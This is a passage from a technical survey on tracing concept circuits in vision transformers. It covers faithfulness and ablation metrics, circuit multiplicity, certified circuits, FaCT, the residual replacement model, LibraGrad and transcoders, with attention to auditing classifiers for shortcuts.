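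Both scores need a comparison with random circuits. In the residual replacement study, circuits of randomly chosen features in the supervised ViT had an average faithfulness of 30.2%. Their average necessity score (one minus completeness) was 78.1%, so removing random features also destroyed most of the output. A necessity score of 80% may therefore be barely better than chance.

Żukowska and colleagues use a simpler definition, in which a circuit is faithful if restricting the model to it lowers task performance by no more than a chosen tolerance $\epsilon$. They also recommend measuring performance with a different metric from the one used to select the edges, since a circuit chosen to preserve a metric will naturally do well on it. They therefore select edges by their effect on logits and test the circuit's classification accuracy.

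Neither score tests the inner edges if the experiment keeps or removes whole nodes, and the ablation test of Granular Concept Circuits has the same weakness. The residual replacement study therefore adds a score it calls causality. It ablates the circuit's nodes in one layer and measures the relative drop in each of the circuit's nodes in later layers. If "seabird" falls from 4 to 2 and "wing" from 5 to 4, the drops are 50% and 20%, and the score is their average, 35%. This test shows that the nodes influence one another, but it can't confirm a particular edge because it ablates a layer's nodes together and averages the drops in later nodes. Random feature circuits in the supervised ViT scored 35.6% on causality.

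### What averages hide

A circuit's faithfulness score can exceed 1. This happens when the circuit leaves out nodes that suppress the class, so its logit for that class is higher than the full model's. Scores above and below 1 can cancel out in an average. A circuit that scores 1.5 on one image and 0.5 on another has a perfect mean of 1.0, although it is off by 0.5 on both.

The residual replacement study caps each value at 1, which lowers the mean in this example to 0.75. But capping still counts the overshoot as a perfect match, so a circuit that scored 1.5 on every image would get a capped score of 1.0. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) instead uses the distance from 1, $|1-f(C)|$, which it calls unfaithfulness. This distance is 0.5 for both images, so the mean is also 0.5.

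The residual replacement study also averages scores over circuit sizes, by taking the area under the curve of score against size. This makes the comparison between methods fair, because no method can benefit from a conveniently chosen size. The average is less useful to someone reading a single graph. A method can have a high average because its circuits with hundreds of features reproduce the output well, while its circuit with three features per layer, small enough to print on a page, reproduces much less of it.

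Faithfulness can also be misleading for a single image when the denominator, the gap between the full model's score and the empty circuit's, is small. Suppose the full model scores 2.5, the empty circuit 2 and the circuit 4. Faithfulness is then $2/0.5=4$, although the circuit is only 1.5 logits off. Wu and colleagues found that extremely poor scores on single prompts often come from a small denominator rather than a defective circuit. *Query Circuits* (2025) found the normalised score unreliable for single questions from broad datasets, such as the MMLU exam questions, and proposed a different metric. The trace of one photograph can have the same problem, so it helps to report the four raw outputs along with the ratios.

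Averaging the ratios also gives such images too much weight. If the circuit recovers 9 logits out of 10 on one image and 2 out of 0.5 on another, the mean of the two ratios is 2.45. Adding up the logits before dividing gives $11/10.5$, or about 1.05, which mostly reflects the first image.

### How the test changes the score

Miller and colleagues list six choices that go into an ablation test:

- how finely to divide the model into components
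- whether to ablate nodes, edges or whole paths
- which replacement value to use
- which token positions to ablate
- whether to destroy the signal in a normal run or restore it in a corrupted one
- whether to intervene on the circuit or on everything else

They compared seven earlier studies of language models and found that no two had made the same choices. They also showed experimentally that seemingly minor changes could strongly affect a circuit's score. They conclude that the score reflects the researcher's method as well as the circuit, because the test determines what task the circuit has to perform. For example, if the ablation replaces activations with their average over waterbird images, that average already contains what those images have in common, so the circuit only has to add what distinguishes this gull.

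Testing nodes when the circuit consists of edges has a particularly large effect. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (Makou, Niu and colleagues, 2026) extracted 75 circuits from five language models for a task that involves copying a word from earlier in the text. Accuracy was up to 85 percentage points lower with only the circuit's edges than with every outgoing edge of its nodes, which includes many connections that the published graph doesn't contain.

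The score can also favour the wrong circuit. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) started from known circuits in language models and made variants of the same size by swapping some components for others. They then checked whether the variant with the higher faithfulness score also did better on new prompts. For most tasks, they judged this by how well the variant reproduced the full model's answers. For one task, completing a year so that it came after a given starting year, they counted valid completions instead. On this task, the worse of two variants scored higher in 4.4% of pairs when activations from other prompts replaced those in the rest of the model, but in 53.4% when zeros did. In the pairs misranked with zeros, the higher-scoring circuit's share of valid completions was, on average, about 26 percentage points lower than the other's.

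Geng and colleagues attribute part of this to the unusual inputs that a circuit receives once a baseline replaces its surroundings. A circuit may score well because it works on these inputs, even though it never receives them in normal operation. When they restored selected signals from the intact model in 100 persistent cases, the ranking became correct in 96. Their standard for the better circuit is also limited, because it too replaces the rest of the model, with activations from other prompts. The high error rate for zeros therefore partly reflects a disagreement between the two tests. But the score misranked some pairs even when it used the same kind of replacement as the standard.

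Whether a feature seems necessary also depends on the baseline, the value that replaces its activation. Yavuz (2026), in *Are Causal Neuron Circuits Unique and Transferable?*, selected 12 neurons in a language model that answered questions about capital cities. Setting them to zero lowered the model's preference for the right answer by 27%, while doing the same to random neurons changed almost nothing. The effect held on new questions. However, replacing the same neurons' activations with those from other questions also changed almost nothing, because the activations were nearly the same for every question. The model depends on these neurons, but there is no evidence that they carry information about any particular capital, even though they would count as a convincing circuit for capitals by the usual criteria. In a vision transformer, a feature that is active on every photograph could likewise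 seem necessary for predicting "waterbird".

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, measured how these choices would affect an audit. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to document the systems' general logic. Mahale searched for circuits in GPT-2 small, an early language model, under 15,840 combinations of settings, then used a fixed rule to turn each circuit into a short statement of which layers were responsible and how many components were involved. About half of the combinations produced no circuit. Two combinations chosen at random from the rest led to different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement gave the early layers as responsible, and the second most common gave the late layers.

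The choice of metric had the most influence, but standardising it reduced the disagreement only to 59.4%. When Mahale held the size of the circuit fixed and compared only the layers, 27% of pairs still disagreed, although random circuits did worse. Each setting came from a published implementation, but a careful analyst might not choose every combination, and the study covers only one model and one task. Even so, an auditor who receives a circuit should ask for the settings and try a few others.

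### Several circuits for one output

Suppose the gull's score is $2+10\max(b,w)$, where $b$ is 1 if the bird looks like a waterbird and $w$ is 1 if there is water. Both are 1 in the photograph, so the model's output is 12. A circuit with only the path from the bird also outputs 12, and so does a circuit with only the path from the water. Both circuits have a faithfulness score of 1, but they would lead to opposite verdicts in an audit.

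Completeness shows that a circuit with only one path is missing something, because removing either path from the model leaves the output at 12. Only a circuit with both paths has a faithfulness of 1 and a completeness of 0. A photograph of the gull in a car park would also distinguish the two smaller circuits, because $w=0$ there and the water circuit's output falls to 2 while the model's stays at 12.

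In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether the usual criteria guarantee a unique explanation, a property they call identifiability. They trained a tiny network to compute XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. The network had two hidden layers of three neurons each, so it was small enough for them to test every possible circuit. They found 85 circuits that reproduced its behaviour perfectly. On average, each circuit could be read as a sequence of logic gates in 535.8 ways that were consistent with the neurons' activations.

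They also worked in the other direction, starting from two different algorithms for XOR and searching for places in the network that matched them. Both algorithms matched, in 159 placements altogether, all with perfect interchange intervention accuracy. So the formal standard of causal abstraction, as researchers apply it, doesn't guarantee a unique answer either.

As the hidden layers grew from two to five neurons, the median number of circuit interpretations in a network rose from 38 to 910,000. Training one network on several logic gates at once reduced the number, perhaps because the network had less spare capacity. Enumerating every circuit is impossible for large networks, but Méloux and colleagues found 3,209 valid circuits in the small final layers alone of a network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones.

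These counts probably overstate the number of substantially different explanations, since circuits that differ by a single unimportant connection count separately. Méloux and colleagues also consider the view that an explanation needn't be unique if it predicts the model's behaviour and helps people control it. That seems partly right for an audit. Two circuits that route the beak through different neurons would lead an auditor to the same decision, but the bird circuit and the water circuit would not. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) points out that explanations which fit the observed data equally well can diverge arbitrarily on new data, where shortcuts cause errors.

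Larger models show both kinds of multiplicity. Yavuz tested language models on two-step questions, such as one whose intermediate step is Simba and whose answer is the lion Scar. Copying the activations of 12 neurons from a run on the first step alone often made the model prefer "Simba". Yavuz then tested all 4,096 subsets of each group of 12. In 17 of the 28 cases where the whole group changed the preferred answer, two subsets with no neurons in common could each change it too. This happened more often when the model had been unsure of its answer (13 of 15 cases) than when it had been confident (4 of 13), although Yavuz chose the cutoff between unsure and confident after seeing some of the results.

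Makou and colleagues found that circuits extracted from common and rare words looked different but worked about equally well on either kind of word. In all but the smallest model, a core of edges shared by most of the groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Mahale, by contrast, found that circuits obtained with different settings were functionally almost uncorrelated. The two results are compatible because Makou and colleagues changed only the inputs, while Mahale changed the discovery method and so may have been measuring something different each time.

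### Certified circuits

If the search returns a different circuit each time, one remedy is to run it many times and keep only what recurs. In *Certified Circuits*, Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026) turned this into a method with a mathematical guarantee. Their procedure works with any discovery algorithm that takes a set of images of one class and returns a set of components:

1. Delete each image from the set with a probability of 60%.
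2. Run the discovery algorithm on the remaining images.
3. Repeat this 1,000 times and count how often each component appears.
4. Include a component if it almost always appears, exclude it if it almost never does, and otherwise abstain. The default threshold is 95% either way.

Abstentions stay out of the final circuit. Reusing stored computations keeps the cost at about 2.4 times that of a single run.

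The guarantee concerns changes to the set of images. If someone swaps one image for another, the algorithm's result can change only in runs where that image escaped deletion, which is 40% of them. A component with more than 95% of the votes will therefore keep more than 55%. With two swaps, at least one of the images survives in 64% of the runs, so the component could lose its majority. In general, a component can withstand $r$ changes as long as

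$$p_{\text{del}}^{\,r}\;\ge\;1.5-\tau$$

Here $p_{\text{del}}$ is the probability of deletion and $\tau$ is the threshold. With the default values, the right side is 0.55, and the left side is 0.6 for one change but only 0.36 for two, so the guarantee covers one change. A guarantee against five changes with the same threshold would require deleting about 89% of the images in each run, which works only if the set is large.

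The paper's theorem states that the decision to include a component stays the same after such a change, but the formula appears to guarantee less. Suppose the algorithm always finds a component unless one unusual image is present. Adding that image would lower the vote from 100% to 60%, which is still a majority but below the 95% threshold, so the procedure would abstain instead of including the component.

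Certified circuits were smaller and more accurate than ordinary ones. On ImageNet, certified circuits from the convolutional network ResNet-101 classified 95% of images correctly with 34% of the components. Ordinary circuits reached 83% with 70%, and the full model reached 78%. On ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that are hard for classifiers, certified circuits classified 94% correctly and the full model 7%. Anani and colleagues also tested a ViT-B/16.

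These accuracies are not evidence of faithfulness. A circuit that classifies 94% of a set of images correctly doesn't reproduce the behaviour of a model that classifies 7% of them correctly. The test also uses only images of the circuit's class, so a waterbird circuit that labelled every image "waterbird" would score 100%. *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation* (2026) proposes a more suitable measure for language models, which compares the circuit's prediction with the model's prediction instead of the correct label, so the circuit must also reproduce the model's mistakes.

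Abstaining could work against an audit. For the class "digital watch", the components that certification removed responded mostly to hands and wrists, which often appear in photographs of watches. Anani and colleagues count this as an advantage, because the circuit then represents the concept of a watch more cleanly. But if the model does use wrists to recognise watches, the certified circuit leaves out the shortcut that the auditor is looking for. For an audit, the list of abstentions may be more useful than the circuit itself. Stability also doesn't prove that a circuit is correct, since a discovery algorithm that always returned the same wrong circuit would pass with a unanimous vote.

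*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) uses neural network verification software to prove that a circuit agrees with the model over a continuous range of inputs, such as all slight variations in a photograph's pixels. This guarantee is closer to what an auditor means by faithful. But according to Anani and colleagues, exact verification limits the method to small models and simple image collections.

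### Statistical tests and known answers

A more modest reply treats a circuit as a hypothesis that can fail. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) develops statistical tests for the properties circuits should have. According to Makou and colleagues, many published circuits fail strict tests of both sufficiency and necessity. An auditor can run a simple test by comparing the traced circuit with 1,000 random circuits of the same size. If only two of them match its faithfulness, its score is unlikely to be due to chance. This test can rule out a circuit that is no better than a random one, but the bird circuit and the water circuit would both pass.

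Models with known mechanisms allow a more direct check of faithfulness scores. Geng and colleagues used ten models from InterpBench, a collection of partly synthetic models whose internal computation is known in advance. The known circuits reproduced at least 97% of the models' answers, but some altered circuits received higher faithfulness scores than the known one while reproducing substantially fewer answers. Nobody could have noticed this in an ordinary model, which has no reference circuit for comparison.

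Testing a method on models with known mechanisms is also useful when an experiment finds no difference. Before concluding that common and rare words share a mechanism, Makou and colleagues trained six small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue. They confirmed by ablation that the rules used different components, and their method detected the difference. Researchers could test concept traces similarly by training a vision transformer with a planted shortcut and checking whether the trace contains it.

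### Building the decomposition into the model

All these tests are necessary because the trace is an approximation made after training. *FaCT* (Faithful Concept Traces), by Parchami-Araghi, Rao and colleagues (2025), makes two changes to the model so that its logits are exact sums of concept contributions.

They start with a B-cos network, in which every layer computes a weighted sum of its inputs without any added constant. If $w$ is a unit's weight vector, scaled to length 1, and $x$ the input, the output is

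$$\big(w\cdot x\big)\,\big|\cos(w,x)\big|^{B-1}$$

The second factor shrinks the output when the input points in a different direction from the weights. For any one image, this factor is a number, so the layer amounts to multiplying the input by a matrix. A stack of such layers also amounts to a single matrix, and the logit is a sum with one term per input.

They then insert a TopK SAE, also without constants in its encoder, and pass only its reconstruction on to the later layers. An ordinary trace has to include an error term for what the SAE missed. Here the later layers never receive the missing part, so it can't affect the prediction. The logit for class $c$ is

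$$L_c=\sum_k \text{Contribution}_{k}^{\,c}$$

where $k$ runs over the concepts. In one example, the concept "yellow" supplies 4.3% of the logit for "school bus". The same property lets the model split each concept's activation exactly among the pixels, and split a late concept among earlier ones.

Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used B-cos networks already trained on ImageNet, both convolutional networks and vision transformers, and left their weights unchanged. FaCT adds an SAE to these networks, which lowered accuracy by less than three percentage points relative to the original B-cos networks. A developer switching from an ordinary ViT would also have to account for any difference in accuracy between that model and a B-cos network.

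FaCT introduces the C²-score to measure whether a concept responds to similar things in different images. For each image, the score uses the pixel contributions to average DINOv2's features over the region that activated the concept. It then computes how similar these averages are between pairs of images, giving more weight to images on which the concept is strongly active, and subtracts the result for a random concept. FaCT's concepts scored 0.37, compared with 0.09 for the channels of the B-cos network. Unlike scores based on human annotations of object parts, the C²-score can be high for a concept such as "ship mast" even if nobody annotated masts. But it depends on which things have similar features in DINOv2, and a concept that always responds to a gull together with the sea around it would count as consistent.

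Thirty-eight volunteers rated how interpretable concepts were on a five-point scale and gave FaCT's concepts much higher ratings than the network's channels. Adding the exact pixel contributions to the example images raised the ratings further, by about half a point for early-layer concepts. The rating for a "background" concept rose by three points, presumably because whole photographs did not show that the subject was irrelevant. These ratings measure plausibility. The experiment more relevant to faithfulness involved deleting concepts in order of their contribution, which reduced the logit and accuracy faster than deleting them in the order given by other importance measures.

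That experiment was still necessary, because an exact sum doesn't show what the output would be without one of the concepts. Take a unit with $B=2$ and weights $(0.6, 0.8)$, and let the input be 4 for "white feathers" and 3 for "blue". The weighted sum is 4.8 and the cosine is 0.96, so the output is about 4.6, of which each concept contributes 2.3. Without "blue", the weighted sum is 2.4 and the cosine falls to 0.6, so the output is about 1.4. The output drops by 3.2 instead of 2.3 because removing "blue" also reduces the contribution of "white feathers". The contributions are exact for this photograph, but the auditor still has to run the model to find out how it would respond to the gull in a car park.

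The deletion experiment also showed that a few concepts contribute to every decision, and removing them from one of the earlier layers sharply reduced accuracy. Like the neurons in Yavuz's experiment on capitals, these concepts may be necessary without explaining why a particular image got its label. Comparing two classes helps because each logit is an exact sum, and so is the difference between two logits, in which a concept that supports both classes equally cancels out. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues compared two classes for a photograph of basketball that the model had labelled "volleyball". Concepts for the ball, the jerseys and the players' limbs contributed to both logits, while other concepts supported only one.

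The concept names are as uncertain as in any other trace. When Parchami-Araghi and colleagues used an automatic method to label the concepts in this example, the best of its three suggestions for the concept they describe as "limbs" was "flexible". The guarantee also covers only the modified model. If a hospital already uses an ordinary ViT, a FaCT model trained on the same X-rays could make the same diagnoses using different evidence. The FaCT model's trace, though exact, would not show whether the hospital's model relies on the tag in the corner.

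## Tracing concepts through the residual stream with sparse autoencoders

To audit the hospital's existing ViT, researchers have to trace that model as it is and accept an approximation. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (NeurIPS 2025), also the source of the hand-labelled features described above, introduces one way to do this, the residual replacement model. The method rewrites the residual stream at each layer as SAE features, then estimates how strongly each layer's features affect those of the next.

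### Nodes and edges

Each layer has its own SAE, so "green" in layer 2 and "green" in layer 3 are separate nodes. Each layer also has a node for its SAE's error. The features and the error add up to the original vector, so the full graph loses no information, but a circuit that keeps only a few nodes per layer loses some.

Edges join only adjacent layers. This is enough because the residual stream is the only route through the network, so anything layer 3 computes must be in the stream at every layer in between to reach layer 9. One edge therefore covers everything that happens in a block, whether the block carries information forward unchanged, moves it between tokens by attention, or transforms it in the MLP.

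The method averages each feature's activation over all tokens to keep the graph readable. With 197 tokens, a single pair of features would otherwise have 38,809 possible connections between tokens. The researchers argue that many tokens encode similar features, so separate connections would add little.

The weight of the edge from feature $u$ to feature $d$ in the next layer is

$$I(u\to d)=\frac{\partial m}{\partial d}\,\frac{\partial d}{\partial u}\,(u-u')$$

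where $m$ is the same class score as in the study's faithfulness formula (the target logit minus the mean logit) and $u'$ is the median activation of $u$. This is attribution patching with one more factor, $\partial m/\partial d$, so the weight estimates how much $u$ changes the class score by way of $d$. Suppose "white feathers" has an activation of 4 on the gull photograph and a median of 0. If each unit of it adds 0.5 to "seabird", and each unit of "seabird" adds 3 to the class score, the edge has a weight of $3\times0.5\times4=6$. The edge from "white feathers" to "snow" could have a weight near zero even if "snow" rose just as much, because "snow" does little for "waterbird". ViSAE's weights, which measure only the change in the later concept, would be equal for the two edges.

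### Selecting the nodes

The method builds a circuit backwards from the prediction:

1. In the last layer, keep the $k$ features with the largest estimated effect on the class score.
2. In the layer before it, add up each feature's edges to the $k$ features already selected, and keep the $k$ features with the highest sums.
3. Repeat this down to the first layer.

Earlier methods for language models ranked a feature by its total effect through all later nodes, whether or not those nodes were in the circuit. The residual replacement model counts only edges to selected features, which can matter for an audit. Suppose "white feathers" has edges worth 3 to selected features and none to others, while "ripples" has edges worth 1 to selected features and 5 to others. Total effect would rank "ripples" higher, 6 to 3, but the residual replacement model ranks "white feathers" higher, 3 to 1. The resulting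 graph is better connected, but it leaves out a feature with twice the influence on the prediction, because most of that feature's effect passes through features that were not selected in the next layer. A larger $k$ reduces this risk but makes the graph harder to read.

The sums are also signed, so a feature's contributions can cancel out if it supports one selected node and suppresses another. A feature that only suppresses selected nodes ranks at the bottom.

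The exact cutoff rule seems to matter little. The researchers also tried keeping a fixed percentage of each layer's features, and adding features until their combined importance passed a threshold. Neither rule changed average faithfulness by more than a point in any of the three models.

### One backward pass instead of 197

A backward pass computes the gradient of a single number. "Seabird" has 197 activations, one per token, so computing its incoming edges would naively take 197 passes. But the graph needs only the total over tokens. The researchers therefore multiply each token's "seabird" activation by its effect on the class score, treat that effect as a constant, and add up the products before computing the gradient:

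$$I(u\to d)=\sum_{i}\nabla_{u_i}\Big[\sum_{j}(\nabla_{d_j}m)\,d_j\Big](u_i-u_i')$$

Here $i$ runs over the tokens of the earlier feature and $j$ over those of the later one. The expression in square brackets is a single number, so it needs only one pass, which gives the same result as 197 passes because the gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients. This is about 200 times faster, and a whole image takes a few seconds on one graphics card.

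### Why transformer gradients are noisy

Edge weights of this kind are only as good as the gradients behind them. Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, traced much of the noise in transformer gradients to a few specific operations. Their starting point is a property they call FullGrad-completeness, which holds if a function's output equals its inputs times their gradients, plus its bias terms times theirs:

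$$f(x)=\frac{\partial f}{\partial x}\,x+\sum_i\frac{\partial f}{\partial b_i}\,b_i$$

Standard convolutional networks have this property because, near any given image, they only multiply the input by a matrix and add a constant. Transformers also multiply and divide activations by one another.

Input times gradient can count the same evidence twice when a model multiplies values together. For $f(x)=x\cdot x$ and $x=3$, the output is 9, but the gradient is 6, so input times gradient gives 18. The method can also miss evidence when a model divides. Before each block, LayerNorm subtracts the mean of a token's entries and divides by their standard deviation. A token with two entries, $(5,1)$, has mean 3 and standard deviation 2, and becomes $(1,-1)$. But $(9,1)$ also becomes $(1,-1)$. Small changes to the entries don't change the result, so the gradient is zero and input times gradient assigns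 zero to both entries. With 768 entries, the individual gradients are not zero, but their products with the entries sum to almost zero.

LibraGrad changes only the backward pass, so the model's predictions stay the same. It treats the standard deviation in LayerNorm, the attention weights, and the gates in activation functions (which determine how much of an input passes through) as constants. In the example, with the standard deviation fixed at 2, the entries 5 and 1 contribute 1.25 and −0.25 to the first output, which add up to the correct value of 1.

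Across seven large vision models, this reduced the average gap between the sum of the attributions and the output from 11.0 to 0.0. Integrated gradients are complete in theory, but the usual 50-step approximation left an average gap of 6.2. Mehri and colleagues also removed the corrections one at a time on EVA2-S and ran a deletion test in which higher scores are better. The score was 71.7 with all corrections and 48.0 with none. It fell to 49.9 without the LayerNorm correction and to 65.2 without the attention correction, while removing the activation function correction made almost no difference. The effect of each correction also depends on the others, since removing both the LayerNorm and attention corrections gave 61.2, a better score than removing the LayerNorm correction alone.

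LibraGrad treats attention weights as constants, so it gives credit for the information an attention head copies but not for which tokens it copies from. If "hooked beak" affects the prediction mainly by increasing the CLS token's attention to the bird's head, the concept's edges will miss most of that influence. AtP* instead recomputes the attention weights exactly.

Applying LibraGrad to SAE features in the residual replacement model required a further correction of the same kind, because the model's SAEs also divide each token by its standard deviation. The model leaves out the bias terms, which reflect interactions between features, so its edge weights do not account for the whole class score.

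### How the model recognises a Granny Smith

The main example in *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* is a photograph of a Granny Smith, a green apple, that a ViT-B/16 classified correctly. The circuit has three features per layer. From layer 0 to layer 5, they mostly respond to green. Features for round shapes appear in layer 6, and by layer 8 they have become features for round fruit. Layer 9 contains a feature that is active only on Granny Smiths. It persists into the circuit's last layer, where it contributes most to the class score.

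The trace identifies both the colour and the shape, which a heatmap does not. Recolouring the apple red would test this account. If it is right, the "Granny Smith" feature should weaken while "round fruit" stays mostly intact.

Much of the graph shows information that the residual stream carried forward from layer to layer, rather than new computation. The researchers found this by comparing the directions of features in adjacent layers. For every feature in the circuit, the feature in the next layer with the most similar direction was also in the circuit. In most layers, the heaviest edges also joined these similar pairs.

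There were three exceptions. Between layers 3 and 4, two features contributed about equally to the same later feature. Their directions had cosine similarities of 0.44 and 0.48 with that feature's direction, and their combination had 0.62, which suggests that the model combined them. Between layers 0 and 1, and between layers 8 and 9, the error node seems to have played a large part. The Granny Smith feature first appears in layer 9, so named features don't capture some of the evidence the model used to get from round fruit to a particular apple.

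Other circuits would raise questions in an audit. In CLIP's circuits for a tennis ball, a wall clock and an oscilloscope, several early features respond to the background. These features could be the start of a shortcut, or the model might need the background to find the object's outline. The graphs don't show which, so an auditor would have to change the background and see whether the prediction stays the same.

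One photograph's circuit also may not represent its class. The researchers compared circuits with 100 features per layer for pairs of images and measured how much they overlapped beyond chance. For two images of the same class, the overlap grew in the later layers. The model can reach similar late features from quite different early ones, so an auditor looking for a shortcut in colours or textures needs to trace many images.

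### Curves and positions

The same procedure can explain a feature instead of a class if we replace the class score $m$ with that feature's activation. For a layer 3 feature that detects the upper half of a curve, the circuit starts with colour contrast features in layer 0. These feed a line detector in layer 1, which feeds a curve detector in layer 2, and the line and curve detectors both feed the layer 3 feature. Researchers had found similar steps in InceptionV1, even though it is a convolutional network with a very different architecture.

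The study also found features that respond to a position in the image regardless of what is there. The researchers identified them by measuring how much information a patch's position gives about whether a feature is active. In the early layers, many of these features respond to a particular row, column or patch, and together they cover the whole image. Features in later layers build on them. In CLIP, for example, a feature for the bottom of the image and one for objects combine into a feature for the background at the bottom.

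### The validation scores

The researchers tested their circuits on 1,500 random images from ImageNet's validation set. The naive version in the table selects nodes by total effect and uses ordinary gradients. They also reimplemented Cross-Layer Attribution, an earlier method for convolutional networks, for comparison. Scores are percentages.

| Score and model | Random features | Naive version | With selection by edges | With corrected gradients too | Cross-Layer Attribution |
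|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faithfulness, supervised ViT | 30.2 | 64.9 | 74.2 | 94.1 | 56.3 |
| Faithfulness, DINOv2 | 27.5 | 58.9 | 64.1 | 85.1 | 41.3 |
| Faithfulness, CLIP | 27.0 | 50.7 | 52.2 | 82.3 | 36.7 |
| One minus completeness, supervised ViT | 78.1 | 94.2 | 93.4 | 99.6 | 92.5 |
| One minus completeness, DINOv2 | 90.1 | 99.0 | 98.8 | 99.8 | 93.8 |
| One minus completeness, CLIP | 84.4 | 99.3 | 99.2 | 99.7 | 93.5 |
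| Causality, supervised ViT | 35.6 | 46.9 | 48.6 | 54.5 | 57.2 |
| Causality, DINOv2 | 33.9 | 42.2 | 43.4 | 54.8 | 54.8 |
| Causality, CLIP | 31.1 | 40.3 | 43.0 | 53.8 | 55.1 |

Correcting the gradients improved faithfulness the most, by 20 to 30 points. Selecting nodes by their edges added 9 points for the supervised ViT but fewer than 2 for CLIP. With both improvements, circuits made of neurons reached only 61.4, 42.8 and 32.4%.

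Each figure is an area under the curve across circuit sizes, so the 94.1% is not the faithfulness of the Granny Smith graph itself. The researchers computed the capped scores at 11 sizes, from no features to all of them, including 0.1%, 1% and 10%. The appendix doesn't specify how much weight each size gets, but the results suggest a linear scale. On that scale, a circuit that recovered nothing with half the nodes and everything with all of them would score 25%, close to the 24.7 to 25.0% that random neuron circuits scored.

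If that is right, half of the area comes from circuits with more than half the features, and only a hundredth from circuits with less than 1% of them. A method could recover none of the output with 2% of the features, half with 5%, 90% with 10% and all of it from 20% upwards, and still score about 94%. In a dictionary of 3,000 features, 2% is 60 features per layer. The Granny Smith graph has three, so an auditor would need a score for that graph itself.

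One minus completeness hardly separates good circuits from bad ones in any of the three models. Random features score 78 to 90%, probably because the damage accumulates from layer to layer. For DINOv2 and CLIP, the naive version scores at least 99%, even though its faithfulness is 26 and 32 points lower than the final version's.

The final circuits close 76 to 92% of the gap between random circuits and a perfect score on faithfulness, but only 29 to 33% of the gap on causality, which tests whether a circuit's nodes influence one another. A perfect causality score would require that removing a circuit's nodes in one layer completely switch off all its later nodes. Even a correct circuit might fail this test if features outside it, or the error node, also feed those later nodes, so the low causality scores don't mean that two-thirds of the edges are wrong.

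Cross-Layer Attribution is the more informative comparison because it matches or slightly exceeds the final circuits on causality, although its faithfulness is 38 to 46 points lower. The researchers attribute this to the method selecting nodes for their effect on later layers and ignoring their effect on the output. So one circuit can reproduce the output much better than another without capturing the influences inside the network any better. Matching the output appears to be easier than capturing those influences, so an auditor who wants to rely on the path from "green" to "Granny Smith" should ablate "green" and measure the change.

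Chen and colleagues later found that SAE circuits were less faithful than circuits from cross-layer transcoders, by 24.4% on average for CLIP. They built their own SAE circuits for the comparison, so the result doesn't show how the residual replacement model would have performed.

### Where a concept was and how it moved

Averaging over tokens removes a concept's location. If "blue" has an activation of 4 on 49 of the 196 patches, its average is about 1, whether those patches show the sea or the plumage of a blue bird. Only relying on the sea would be a shortcut, but the node looks the same in both cases. Position features don't solve this, because a graph that contains both "blue" and "bottom of the image" doesn't show that the blue was at the bottom.

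Opposite effects on different tokens can also cancel out, as in any graph that sums over positions. If blue plumage lowers the "waterbird" score by 3 and blue sea raises it by 3, the edge has zero weight, and "blue" may drop out of the circuit even though the model used it in both places.

Some of this information could be kept without extra computation. The fast computation has to merge the later feature's tokens, but it produces a separate value for each of the earlier feature's tokens before adding them up. For any edge, an auditor could plot those values on the photograph to see whether the "blue" that affected "seabird" was in the water. Plots for late layers would need more cautious interpretation, because information mixes between tokens.

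The average also merges the CLS token with the patches. A supervised ViT reads its prediction from the CLS token alone, so the evidence has to move to that token at some point, and the graph doesn't show when. The researchers say the CLS token's interactions with other tokens could be worth studying and leave this to future work. Giving each feature separate nodes for the patches and the CLS token would at most double the size of the graph.

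Treating each block as a single step hides how a concept moved. An edge from "water" to "seabird" could mean that an MLP block combined information already present in one token, or that a head copied information from the other side of the image. Żukowska and colleagues object that feature circuits show which information a network encodes but not how it travels. This may not matter much to an auditor who only wants to know whether water contributed to the prediction, but it matters more to a developer who wants to find and change the head that brings in the information about water.

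The study's experiments don't estimate how much is lost through these simplifications. They vary the cutoff rule and compare the method with Cross-Layer Attribution, but they don't include a version that keeps tokens separate or shows attention explicitly. Later work on vision transformers mostly combines tokens too. Chen and colleagues add up edge weights over all positions, and *Metonymic Circuits for Abstract Concept Grounding in Vision Transformers* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2026) averages activations over patches to trace how models connect icons of fire or an upset face with the word "angry". Comparing the graphs from these methods therefore won't reveal what is lost by combining tokens.

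## Tracing concepts with transcoders

An edge in the residual replacement model applies only to the photograph that produced it. To learn how a classifier connects "blue" and "seabird" in general, a researcher would have to trace thousands of photographs and average the results. Transcoders, which are sparse networks trained to approximate MLP blocks, partly avoid this because a researcher can read some of the connections between their features directly from their weights.

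### Imitating an MLP block

An SAE receives an activation vector and tries to return the same vector. A transcoder receives the vector that enters an MLP block and tries to predict the vector that comes out. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used this design for language models:

$$z=\mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}x+b_{\text{enc}}),\qquad \mathrm{TC}(x)=W_{\text{dec}}\,z+b_{\text{dec}}$$

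$$\mathcal L=\|\mathrm{MLP}(x)-\mathrm{TC}(x)\|^2+\lambda\|z\|_1$$

The second term of the loss adds up the activations, which pushes most of them to zero. A transcoder is the same kind of network as an SAE except for its target, and this difference affects the edges.

Suppose an MLP block contains a hidden unit that computes $\mathrm{ReLU}(a-2)$, where $a$ is the activation of the SAE feature "blue" before the block, and the unit's output is the activation of the SAE feature "sea" after it. On a photograph with $a=1$, the gradient from "blue" to "sea" is 0, so the trace has no edge between them. On a photograph with $a=4$, the gradient is 1. Each gradient is correct for its photograph but doesn't show how the block responds across the range of $a$. In a real ViT-B/16, the block has 3,072 hidden units between the two features, and each unit has its own non-linear response.

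Transcoder features take the place of those hidden units. If feature $s$ in one layer writes its decoder vector $d_s$ to the residual stream, and feature $t$ in a later layer reads from the stream with its encoder vector $e_t$, then $s$ contributes

$$z_s\,(d_s\cdot e_t)$$

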